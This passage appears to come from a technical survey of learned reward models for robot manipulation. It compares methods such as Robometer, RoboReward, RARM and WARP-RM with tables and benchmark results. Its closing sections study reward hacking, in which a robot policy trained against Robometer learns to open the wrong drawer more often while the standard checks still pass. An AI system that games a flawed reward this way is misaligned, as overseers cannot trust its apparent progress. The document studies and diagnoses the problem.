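Operators often leave the camera running after they finish a task, so frames showing a completed task would count as incomplete in the progress and success losses. For each data source, the researchers watched ten videos and chose a point, typically 80 to 95 per cent of the way through, after which every frame counts as finished. This took about two minutes per source.

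They built the pairs for the preference loss in three ways, none of which required new human comparisons:

- *Different quality.* Two runs have the same instruction, but one succeeded and the other failed, or evaluators gave one a higher score.
- *Different tasks.* One video matches the instruction and the other shows another task. The mismatched video loses the comparison, and its progress label is 0 throughout.
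- *Rewound clips.* A successful video played forwards beats a version in which part of it runs backwards.

Robometer processes two videos together, so it can compare them in detail, whereas a Bradley–Terry model scores each video separately. In a direct test, processing the videos together raised Kendall's τ for ranking failed, suboptimal and successful runs from 0.33 to 0.64. However, the comparisons aren't guaranteed to be consistent, so the network could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Such cycles don't affect policy training because it uses the progress output, which is a single number for each frame.

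The progress output still benefits from the comparisons because all three outputs share one network. The table shows results on runs from three universities. None of the tested models was trained on these runs. The last column is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Correlation with time (VOC) | Ranking of runs (τ) | Success minus failure |
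|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed runs added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If ties are ignored, a τ of 0.31 means about 66 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82 per cent. VOC barely changes. Even with failures in the training data, the average gap between success and failure is only 0.32, so a fixed threshold on the progress score would be an unreliable test of success. This helps explain why Robometer has a separate success output.

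Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also removed one kind of pair at a time. τ fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without pairs of different quality, to 0.56 without pairs from different tasks, and to 0.48 without rewound clips. The artificial failures made by rewinding therefore contributed more to this model than genuine ones, although they look unlike most real setbacks. This is probably because any successful video can be rewound, while the failed runs cover a much smaller range of tasks and robots.

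RoboReward, the VLM that grades runs from 1 to 5, was the best of the other models, with a τ of 0.50. ReWiND's architecture scored 0.01 even after the researchers enlarged it and trained it on the same million trajectories as Robometer, so the pretrained VLM is essential. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so about a third of its lead over RoboReward comes from the method and two thirds from the additional data.

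### Robometer as a training reward

Robometer's better rankings were accompanied by better results in robot learning. In the single-stage task, Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, while RoboReward raised it to 55. In a harder task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. A VLM split the task into two stages, and Robometer's success output determined when to move to the second. The success rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward.

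Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained policies on a fixed set of recordings of good and poor runs by a type of arm absent from Robometer's training data. On two tasks, Robometer's rewards gave an average of 2.4 times the success rate of the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a single reward at the end of the run. They attribute the difference to frequent feedback, which lets the algorithm learn from nearby rewards instead of tracing a final result back through the whole run.

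Robometer is also a good starting point for further training. On RoboFAC, a collection of failures and corrections, its τ was 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after. Fine-tuning the original VLM on the same data gave a τ of 0.10.

### Changed instructions and clipped videos

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) obtains its failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot. If the instruction becomes "place pepper in the shelf", the video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the right object to the wrong place. If it becomes "clean the pot on the stove", the video shows no progress.

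Several language models produce these instructions. One describes the video and plans ways to fall short of the instruction, another writes a command for each grade from 1 to 4, and a final check rejects commands that don't fit the video. The researchers also cut successful videos short so the task appears unfinished. They added about 7,300 real policy runs from RoboArena with human scores, which brought the total to about 45,000 training examples.

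This method requires few resources and trains the model to account for the instruction. Its main limitation is that the altered examples never show the robot fumbling. The robot competently performs either a different task or the right task until the video stops.

Lee and colleagues measured the average error in grades on a test set that people had checked. They trained the smaller, 4B version of the model on three sets of data:

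| Training data | Error, whole test set | Error, real policy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the error on the whole test set but made almost no difference on the real policy runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are not enough to train a general reward model. This is plausible, because without the artificial failures every training video from the other robots had a grade of 5, so the model could learn to give any such video a 5.

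But the rest of the test set consists of successful videos and the same kinds of altered example, so some of the improvement comes from training on examples like those in the test. The results don't show that training with changed instructions helps a model recognise a slipping grasp. Real failures from several other types of robot would be a better test.

The real-robot results are more persuasive. Lee and colleagues trained an arm on two tasks using the larger, 8B model, which gave one score at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

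| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward therefore produced most of the improvement that a human judge did. The comparison with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, also agrees with the error test, in which RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.665 and Gemini 0.906. In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the success of the resulting policy.

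In another of their simulations, a model that learned to predict progress trained policies almost as quickly as the simulator's true success signal did, while a model that learned to predict only success or failure was much worse. Five-point scores worked about as well as continuous ones and are easier for people to assign consistently.

### Failures staged in a simulator

A simulator can produce the missed grasps and dropped objects that relabelling leaves out. Fang, Dong and colleagues (*DenseReward*, 2026) divide a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and disrupt a chosen stage. They turn off the planner's collision avoidance to cause a collision, and shift the grasp target to make the gripper miss and close on air. They also rotate the arm at random while it carries an object, which can make the object fall.

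A program then labels every frame with a score. In a miss, the score rises until the gripper closes, then decays. In a recovery, it falls at the collision and rises again once the robot finds a clear path. The program also checks that the intended event happened, since a badly aimed gripper sometimes catches the object anyway.

The simulator produced about 12,500 runs, and three existing datasets brought the total to about 27,000. Leaving failures out of the training data raised the average error on the test set from 0.081 to 0.131, which is evidence that failures help. But even with failures included, the error was 0.259 on the real robot runs, compared with at most 0.081 on each simulated source. A constant guess of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25 if the labels were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only 255 of the simulated runs show a recovery, although retries are among the hardest cases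 for a progress score.

Fang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without DenseReward on a real robot arm. The arm stacked cups successfully in 8 of 10 trials with DenseReward and 6 without it, and put a ball in a basket in 7 trials with it and 4 without. With so few trials, chance could account for these differences.

### Failures labelled by event

Staged failures are limited to those the designers think of. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let a trained policy attempt 85 tasks and kept all 124,354 runs, 69 per cent of which were failures. They added detailed labels to 29,500 runs on 50 simulated tasks. The labels cover 36 types of error, such as losing a grasp or using the wrong object, and 15 types of unmet condition, such as an object that never reached its container. They also record whether the robot recovered.

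Progress depends on a checklist for each task. If a task has P phases and phase p has N_p steps, of which c_p are complete and still valid, then

progress = (1/P) · (c_1/N_1 + c_2/N_2 + … + c_P/N_P)

The four phases of handing a block from one arm to the other are gripping, presenting, handing over and placing. If the first two are complete and one of the two handover steps is done, progress is (1 + 1 + ½ + 0)/4 = 0.625. If the robot drops the block, the steps that the drop undoes no longer count, so progress falls.

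A VLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marks which steps are complete and proposes the error labels. Its error labels agreed with a human reference 82 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time. People corrected the annotations that the checks flagged, but some errors presumably remain.

Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all these labels. Its reward after each short sequence of actions is

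r = change in progress + (success estimate, at the end) − (penalties for predicted errors)

Rewarding the change in progress prevents a robot from collecting reward by resting halfway, but it also makes gains and losses cancel. Suppose progress goes from 0 to 0.5, falls to 0.25 after a slip, and then reaches 1. The changes add up to 1, as in a clean run, and the success estimate adds about 1 in both cases. Without discounting, only the penalties give the clean run a higher total reward.

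The policy results fit this argument. Zhao and colleagues trained policies on five simulated tasks and tested each on 100 scenes per task:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with error penalties | 50.6% |

Rewarding only progress and success did no better than the simulator's single success-or-failure signal at the end, so the penalties probably account for most of the improvement. About four fifths of the gain over the simulator's signal came from two of the five tasks, pressing a stapler and adjusting a bottle.

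### Why error figures don't compare across labels

Fang et al. and Zhao et al. each used their own labels to test earlier reward models. The last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher final score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Progress error, DenseReward labels | Progress error, RoboFailAtlas labels | Telling success from failure, RoboFailAtlas |
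|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Robometer | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| DenseReward | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| RoboFailAtlas model | – | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Each group's model has by far the lowest error on that group's own labels, and DenseReward's advantage disappears on the other group's labels. Different tasks and camera views explain some of this. The groups also chose different scales for progress, so a model trained on one scale will look inaccurate on the other even if it tracks the robot's progress correctly.

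Ranking doesn't depend on the scale in this way. Robometer has a larger progress error than RoboReward on both sets of labels, but it separates successes from failures much better.

With the number of runs fixed at about 4,700, training the RoboFailAtlas model on 50 tasks instead of 10 reduced its average error on all 50 tasks from 0.176 to 0.126, but increased its error on the original 10 from 0.120 to 0.139. Using about 23,600 runs from the 50 tasks reduced both errors. A general reward model therefore seems to need both many tasks and many runs of each, which is expensive if people have to check the labels.

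### Learning values from a policy's own outcomes

Another option is to record only whether each attempt succeeded and have the algorithm infer which moments mattered. Physical Intelligence did this for π∗0.6 with a method called RECAP. The reward is −1 for each step before the end, 0 at the end of a successful run, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. A value function learns to predict the total reward from any frame onwards. If a run is certain to succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left.

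The value function then scores the robot's actions by comparing results with earlier predictions. Suppose the value is −40 when the gripper reaches a drawer handle. If it is −25 ten steps later, the robot has lost 10 points and is predicted to lose 25 more, for a total of 35, which is 5 better than first predicted. If the gripper slips and the value is −70 instead, the total is 80, which is 40 worse.

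RECAP marks actions as good or bad according to this difference, called the *advantage*. The policy trains on both kinds, with the mark as an additional input, and receives the "good" mark when it runs. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without imitating them. People sometimes take over to correct the robot, and RECAP always marks their corrections as good. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

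Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, predict the probability of success instead of the remaining cost. Their model, eVTA₀, uses the fact that today's best estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's:

p_t = E[p_{t+1} | everything seen so far]

Suppose a robot has a drawer half open. It is equally likely to keep its grip, which raises the probability of success to 0.9, or to slip, which lowers it to 0.3. The correct value now is the average, 0.6. During training, the target for the last frame of each run is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the target for every earlier frame is the model's own estimate for the next step. Over many updates, information about the outcome spreads back to the start of the run, even though nobody has labelled the earlier frames.

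Wu and colleagues use p_t − 1 as the reward, which is negative at every step until success is certain. If the reward were p_t itself, a robot could collect more reward by waiting in a promising position, the same flaw as in the first hand-coded drawer reward.

As the robot gets better at recovering, the value of 0.3 after a slip becomes too low, so Wu and colleagues keep retraining the reward on new attempts while the policy learns. In real-robot tests, this raised the overall success rate by 20 to 26 per cent over the starting policies. Under unfamiliar conditions the gain was 35 to 36 per cent, 15 to 20 per cent more than with a fixed reward.

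eVTA₀'s output is only roughly a probability, because the researchers give some failed runs a final target above 0 to make better use of them. Outcome labels also don't record how a robot reached its result. If the label records only whether the lid ended up on the table, a run in which the lid hit the bowl on the way still counts as a success, and training raises the score of the frames that show the collision.

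## What learned manipulation rewards get wrong on real executions

Liang, Lin and colleagues built a test, RRM-Bench-1K, as part of their survey to compare reward models on the same labels. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. They ran 27 evaluators on it: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs, and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers.

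The videos show five types of robot running trained policies, with up to three cameras per attempt, and the failures were not staged. For each task, annotators listed the conditions that earn credit, such as each book being back on the shelf, and marked the moments when the robot met or lost one. A program turned these marks into a score for every moment. If a robot shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf, the score rises and then falls.

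The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which a run can look better, or worse, than it is:

| Situation | Example from the videos | What a good reward model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but doesn't water the plant | Score the run below one that waters the plant |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score the run below one that uses the right basket |
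| Achievement later lost | The robot knocks over the shelf that holds a book it had put back | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Missing decisive view | The wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts a bottle opener inside | Report that the view is not good enough |

### Judging finished runs

The best models are good at comparing finished attempts. In 28 of the tasks, some attempts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85 per cent of these tasks. Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, both did so in 75 per cent. Choosing at random would be right in 44 per cent, and TOPReward was below that at 38 per cent. The gap between 85 and 75 per cent is only about three tasks.

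Final scores also work well as a filter. Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the highest-scoring tenth of attempts under each model. All the attempts kept using Robometer's scores had completed the task, as had 93 per cent of those kept using RoboReward's. In a random selection, 47 per cent would have.

The models differed most on failures that resemble success. For 34 failed attempts involving a missing effect or a broken instruction, the researchers counted how often the final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. This happened in 3 per cent of cases with Flora-Rewarder, 6 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol, 9 per cent with Robometer, 50 per cent with VLAC-Cut and 72 per cent with VLAC-8B. VLAC-Cut's training data includes failures and recoveries, so training on such data does not by itself prevent this error.

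### Noticing lost progress

Dense scores did much worse. The researchers checked whether each model's score moved in the same direction as the label over each one-second step. The label changed in 17,381 steps and fell in 1,702 of those.

They measured how well each model detected the falls with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model reported. F1 is high only if both are high.

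The best F1 score with a single camera was 0.37, from GPT-6.1 Sol when it scored a whole video at once. About 74 per cent of the falls it flagged were real, but it detected only 24 per cent of those that occurred. When it compared two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36 per cent of the falls, but only 33 per cent of those it flagged were real, and its F1 score was 0.34.

Reporting a fall at every step would give a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.18. Several specialised models scored below this, including PRIMO-R1 at 0.15 and RoboReward at 0.07. The best specialised model with one camera, VLAC-Cut, scored 0.27. Larger versions of the same model were hardly better than smaller ones.

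The models also made different kinds of errors. RoboReward has only five grades, and its output stayed the same in 73 per cent of the steps. The typical specialised model's output fluctuated, falling in a quarter of the steps where the robot made progress. The output of VLMs that scored whole videos fell in only 2 to 4 per cent of steps, and these models missed most of the real losses of progress.

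Two features of the test may exaggerate these failures. About half of the falls occur at the end of a failed attempt, when the labelling program withdraws credit it had provisionally granted. A reward model that never gave this credit would have nothing to withdraw, but the test would still count a missed fall. Some models also score very few frames. Robometer scores eight per video, about two seconds apart in a typical 15-second video, and the researchers fill in the values between them. The model may therefore never receive a frame that shows a brief slip.

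Detection also depends heavily on what caused the fall, which neither feature explains. Every VLM reported falls at least 10 percentage points more often after a drop or a failed release than it did overall. After a placement at the wrong destination, no VLM exceeded its overall rate by more than 4 points. Robometer exceeded its overall rate by 19 points, but no specialised model detected more than half of these falls. A dropped object looks like a setback in almost any task, but a product lowered into the wrong basket looks like progress to a model that doesn't check the instruction. In one such run, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion.

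Models responded more clearly when a robot lost progress it had already made. Robometer detected 55 per cent of these setbacks, but RoboReward detected none. In the run with the fallen shelf, scores from five of the nine models shown dropped to 0.05 or below, while those from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the accident. All 66 of these setbacks come from seven attempts, so another set of videos could easily change the ranking.

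### A clock gets a perfect score

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures only whether scores rise over a successful video, so it would not reveal most of these errors. To show this, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested a clock that ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. The table compares its results with those of several models. The middle column gives Kendall's τ for attempts at the same task.

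| Evaluator, one camera | VOC | Ranking of finished runs (τ) | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 0.324 | 0.113 | 0.202 |

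The clock has the highest VOC, although it never reports a fall and gives every finished run the same score. RoboReward's VOC is two and a half times that of the small Robo-Dopamine model, but its F1 on falls is about a third as high.

Choosing between specialised models by VOC is still better than choosing at random for detecting falls. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1 on falls, so choosing by VOC would select the worse detector about a third of the time instead of half.

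The models' own scores also tend to follow elapsed time. The researchers examined 131 attempts in which progress fell at some point or the robot never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with actual progress in most of these attempts. This happened in 75 per cent of attempts for Robometer and 39 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so the tendency is slight and does not prove that the models merely measure time.

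### When the camera doesn't show the outcome

A reward model can't observe what will happen next, and it may also miss what has already happened because an arm or cabinet blocks the camera's view or the action is out of frame. More than a third of the single-camera videos in RRM-Bench-1K lack some or all of the evidence needed to judge the task.

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the successful bottle-opener run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. Anyone who had only the wrist camera's score would think the run had failed almost completely, because a low score can mean either that the robot did very little or that the camera didn't show what it did.

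None of the evaluators, as tested, could indicate that the evidence was missing. The specialised models return a score for every query, and the VLM prompts didn't offer the option. The result therefore describes how people currently query these models, and a VLM might give a useful answer if asked whether the view was sufficient. ProgressLM, which was not tested, can mark a question as unanswerable, but it does so when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, not when something blocks the view.

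The researchers compared 347 videos with a poor view to clear views of the same attempts. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls, was lower with the poor view for 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.129.

In another 22 videos, the camera captured no evidence about the task. When comparing pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven VLMs labelled 55 to 99 per cent of the steps as progress, but the prompt allowed only progress or regress as answers. When the VLMs scored whole videos and could leave a score unchanged, their scores barely changed. This is sensible, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the task advanced out of sight. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that future tests should treat it as correct.

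Extra cameras helped models that could combine the views. On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it compared pairs of moments using all three views. Its Macro-F1 was also higher than that of a majority vote over its three single-camera judgments, so the improvement did not come only from having three chances to answer. When the VLMs scored whole videos, however, the majority vote did better than giving them all three views together.

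With several camera views instead of one, all four Robo-Dopamine models improved by 0.07 to 0.10 in Macro-F1. Part of this gain may arise because the single-camera test put the same image in three slots meant for different cameras. The models still did better with a poor main view plus two others than with one clear view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. For all seven specialised models tested with several cameras, switching which camera provided the main view changed more judgments than rerunning the same input.

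### Withholding reward from uncertain matches

A reward model could give no reward until it is confident. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with one successful demonstration per task. The researchers train a network on ordinary videos, with no robot data, to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same stretch of action. Clips played backwards count as mismatches, so the network has to use direction as well as appearance.

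While the robot practises, RARM compares its latest frames with every clip in the demonstration. The best match has a progress value π, which is its position in the demonstration from 0 to 1. The current progress estimate p_t is then

p_t = π, if the match is strong enough and π > p_{t−1}

p_t = p_{t−1}, otherwise

The robot receives a reward of 1 when p_t rises and 0 otherwise. The match threshold comes from comparing the demonstration's clips with one another.

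Suppose RARM's progress estimate for a robot opening a drawer is 0.4. A strong match at 0.6 raises the estimate to 0.6 and earns a reward, while a weak match at 0.9 earns nothing. If the robot then knocks the drawer shut, the estimate stays at 0.6. RARM therefore can't reward the robot twice for opening the drawer to the same point, but it also can't record that the drawer has closed.

Yang and colleagues tested the reward on a real two-armed robot. The table gives successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts.

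| Task | Before practice | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser from a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

These improvements are large, especially for folding, but they don't isolate the benefit of the confidence rule because RARM also had a demonstration of each task. Direct evidence for the rule is more limited. Removing the rule or making it too strict hurt learning in two simulated tasks. In one pair of real folding runs, the failed run earned half as much reward as the successful run when the rule was applied, but almost twice as much when it was removed.

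In simulation, the researchers also pushed the arm 20 centimetres off course mid-attempt. The push cut the success rate of policies trained with RARM from 96 to 48 per cent, and of those trained with Robometer from 49 to 24 per cent. Both lost about half of their success rate, so RARM's lead after the push mostly reflects its higher success rate without it. After smaller pushes, however, RARM's policies kept a larger share of their original success rate than Robometer's did.

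A weak match can mean that something is blocking the camera, that the robot has failed, or that the robot has found a good method the demonstration doesn't show. RARM gives no reward in any of these cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that covering different ways to solve a task remains an open problem.

### Predicting a distribution over progress

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) assigns a probability to each of several amounts of progress, which could in principle show when a prediction is uncertain. It learns from successful demonstrations replayed at changing speeds, sometimes backwards. For each frame in a clip, the amounts are 30 possible distances from the clip's first frame, measured in recording time. The change in predicted distance from one frame to the next gives a speed of progress, where 1 is the average pace of the reference demonstrations, 0 is a standstill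 and a negative value means the robot is undoing its work.

Yu and colleagues' score uses only the average predicted change, so it doesn't distinguish a confident prediction that the robot has stopped from a prediction that forward and backward movement are equally likely. Both predictions average to zero, but only the second is uncertain.

The average is still useful for selecting training data. The researchers kept only the parts of human demonstrations that ended with the robot progressing faster than the reference pace, and gave the fastest parts the most weight. They then trained policies to fold crumpled T-shirts:

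| Demonstrations available | Policy trained on all of them | Policy trained on WARP-RM's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 seconds long | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Up to 90 seconds long | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Up to 120 seconds long | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The longer recordings contain more pauses and retries, which a policy trained on all the recordings learns to copy. A larger test used 512 simulated scenes in which a robot put bottles in a bin. The policy trained on WARP-RM's selection placed 290 bottles an hour, compared with 237 for the one trained on all the data and 271 for the one trained using the best rival selection method. A policy trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data placed 230, so the benefit doesn't come from using less data.

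Yu and colleagues also compared the predicted speed with human annotations of mistakes in T-shirt folding. In 23 of 24 cases, the predicted speed was lower during the mistake than during a productive stretch of the same length in the same recording. This is good evidence that the average detects mistakes in this task, though all the experiments used one type of robot. As Liang, Lin and colleagues note, nobody has tested WARP-RM's distribution, or RARM's confidence rule, against labels of what the camera shows. Such a test could show, for instance, whether the distribution widens when an arm blocks the camera.

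### Adding history and edited failures

When a robot has to insert a block four times, the current frame alone doesn't show which insertion the robot has just finished. The original Robo-Dopamine compares two moments and predicts how much of the remaining task the robot completed between them, or how much of its progress it lost. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds earlier frames from the same attempt to the model's input.

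They also create failures by editing images. For example, an image generator removes the object from the gripper in frames from successful runs, or replaces it with the wrong one. Harmless edits change only the background, add irrelevant objects or partly hide the scene. If the original frame has progress g, a harmless edit keeps the label g and a failure gets −g.

The model learns to predict the change between two moments as a share of the largest change possible. For a move from progress a to progress b, the target is

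(b − a) / (1 − a), if progress rises

(b − a) / (a − L), if it falls

where L is −1 if either image shows one of these failures and 0 otherwise. A normal advance from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If an edit puts the wrong object in the gripper at progress 0.6, the label changes from 0.6 to −0.6, and the target is −1.2/1.6 = −0.75.

Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without each addition. In every case, the learned reward supplemented an ordinary success signal.

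| Reward | Three simulated tasks, average success | Real insertions, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal only, longer training | 85.8% | 48 |
| Learned reward, neither addition | 72.2% | 46 |
| With history | 75.1% | 67 |
| With edited images | 80.6% | 50 |
| With both | 86.8% | 71 |

History accounted for most of the difference in the repeated insertions, as one would expect. The edited images helped more in simulation, where training with the full reward ended only one point better than training with the success signal alone, but reached this level after 300 rounds instead of 1,000. The researchers trained each version once, so small differences could be due to chance.

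The offline results are harder to interpret. Adding frames for context raised the correlation with the correct order from 0.906 to 0.958 on harmlessly edited videos. But those extra frames came from the successful run behind each edited video, and a robot attempting a task has no such run to consult. (In the policy experiments, the history came from the robot's own attempt.)

The treatment of blocked views is also questionable. An image with the object partly hidden gets the same progress label as the unobstructed original, which always comes from a successful run. This should keep the score from falling when a hand passes in front of the camera, but it could also train the model to score a run as successful when the outcome is hidden, instead of abstaining.

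On RRM-Bench-1K, preview releases of the second-generation model had F1 scores of 0.24 and 0.23 on falls with one camera, compared with 0.20 and 0.21 for the original. Extra cameras raised the new scores to 0.32 and 0.31. These tests did not supply the earlier frames, so they did not test the model's main addition on natural failures.

### Reworded instructions, new viewpoints and new robots

A reward model should give the same score whether the instruction is "open the middle drawer" or "pull out the drawer in the middle". Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 real-robot trajectories and 21,673 verified rewordings, about nine per trajectory. Rewording alone could change a general-purpose VLM's verdict on the same video from failure to success. Inconsistency grew as the wording moved further from the original, and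 neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically as robot rewards were substantially more consistent.

A reward model that ignored the instruction would be perfectly stable, so its scores must also respond to changes in what the instruction asks for. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested this by narrowing the instruction, for instance from several objects to one. In 322 comparisons, the robot had finished the narrower task but not the full one, so the narrower instruction should have received the higher score. It did in 68 to 90 per cent of cases with VLMs that scored whole videos, but in only 29 to 38 per cent with the four Robo-Dopamine models.

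*Beyond Pixels* (2026) warns that reward models trained on large demonstration datasets can also misjudge scenes that differ only in appearance. RARM offers some evidence that a model can avoid this, since one network trained on ordinary videos worked on all four real tasks despite changes in lighting and clutter. Yang and colleagues nevertheless expect that RARM may become less reliable when the robot, viewpoint or scene changes greatly.

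## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward

Suppose a reward model badly overrates a kind of run that occurs about once in a thousand. If the model only has to pick the best of four plans, the four will include such a run about 0.4 per cent of the time. A robot that practises 5,000 times will produce about five of them by accident, and if they score well, the learning algorithm will make them more common with each round of practice. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to be more accurate the more strongly it is optimised against, and that full policy training should come last, after tests on selection and small policy updates.

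When Singh and colleagues trained robots against fixed success classifiers, the policies failed every trial. Luo and colleagues' policy got better at its task while making one particular mistake more often, which is harder to notice than complete failure.

### Success and failure rising together

The task is again to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer starts partly open. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt that pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out and doesn't complete the task. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1 per cent. The other 68.7 per cent failed in other ways.

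Luo and colleagues fine-tuned this policy using Robometer's estimate of success at the last frame as the reward. Each training run had 5,040 practice attempts. They also trained policies on RoboReward, Robometer's published training recipe, and the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The last row of the table shows a modified Robometer reward that they designed as a fix.

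| Reward | Success, simulation (change in points) | Wrong-object failures, simulation (change in points) | Success, real arm | Wrong-object failures, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | – | – |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
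| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Both rates rose in all five training runs that used Robometer as the reward. With true completion as the reward, only the success rate clearly rose. The other rate changed by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The starting policy, the learning algorithm and the amount of practice were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

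The published method rewards the policy for predicted progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment, the estimate passed that threshold in 89 per cent of failures involving the wrong object, compared with 73 per cent of successes.

The real-arm figures come from 120 trials per condition, with policies trained only in simulation. Wrong-object failures nearly tripled after training on Robometer. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and true completion is fairly clear in direction but uncertain in size, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The differences in success on the real arm are small enough to be due to chance.

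### Why the usual checks pass

A developer would normally check whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks here.

On the starting policy's attempts, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure is 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. Against wrong-object failures alone, it is only 0.539. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Wrong-object failures make up 17 per cent of all failures, and the probability for the remaining 83 per cent is 0.914:

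0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

A model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still get 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.76, which many developers would consider respectable.

To find out why the scores were so close, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts under different instructions. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 with the correct instruction. When the instruction named the top drawer instead, the average rose to 0.75, although it should have fallen. With "pick up the cup", it dropped to 0.01. Robometer's score therefore depends on the type of task but not reliably on which drawer the instruction names, and RoboReward has the same flaw.

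The second check passes because the policy has many other failures that training can turn into either successes or wrong-object failures. A separate study with a different starting policy compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Across five training runs, 302 attempts that had ended in neither outcome became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from success to wrong-object failure. Measured by success rate alone, the policy improved steadily.

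### The reweighting formula

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes grow. Assume that training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. β sets how much a departure from the starting policy costs, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The best policy gives each run τ the probability

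P_new(τ) = P_old(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

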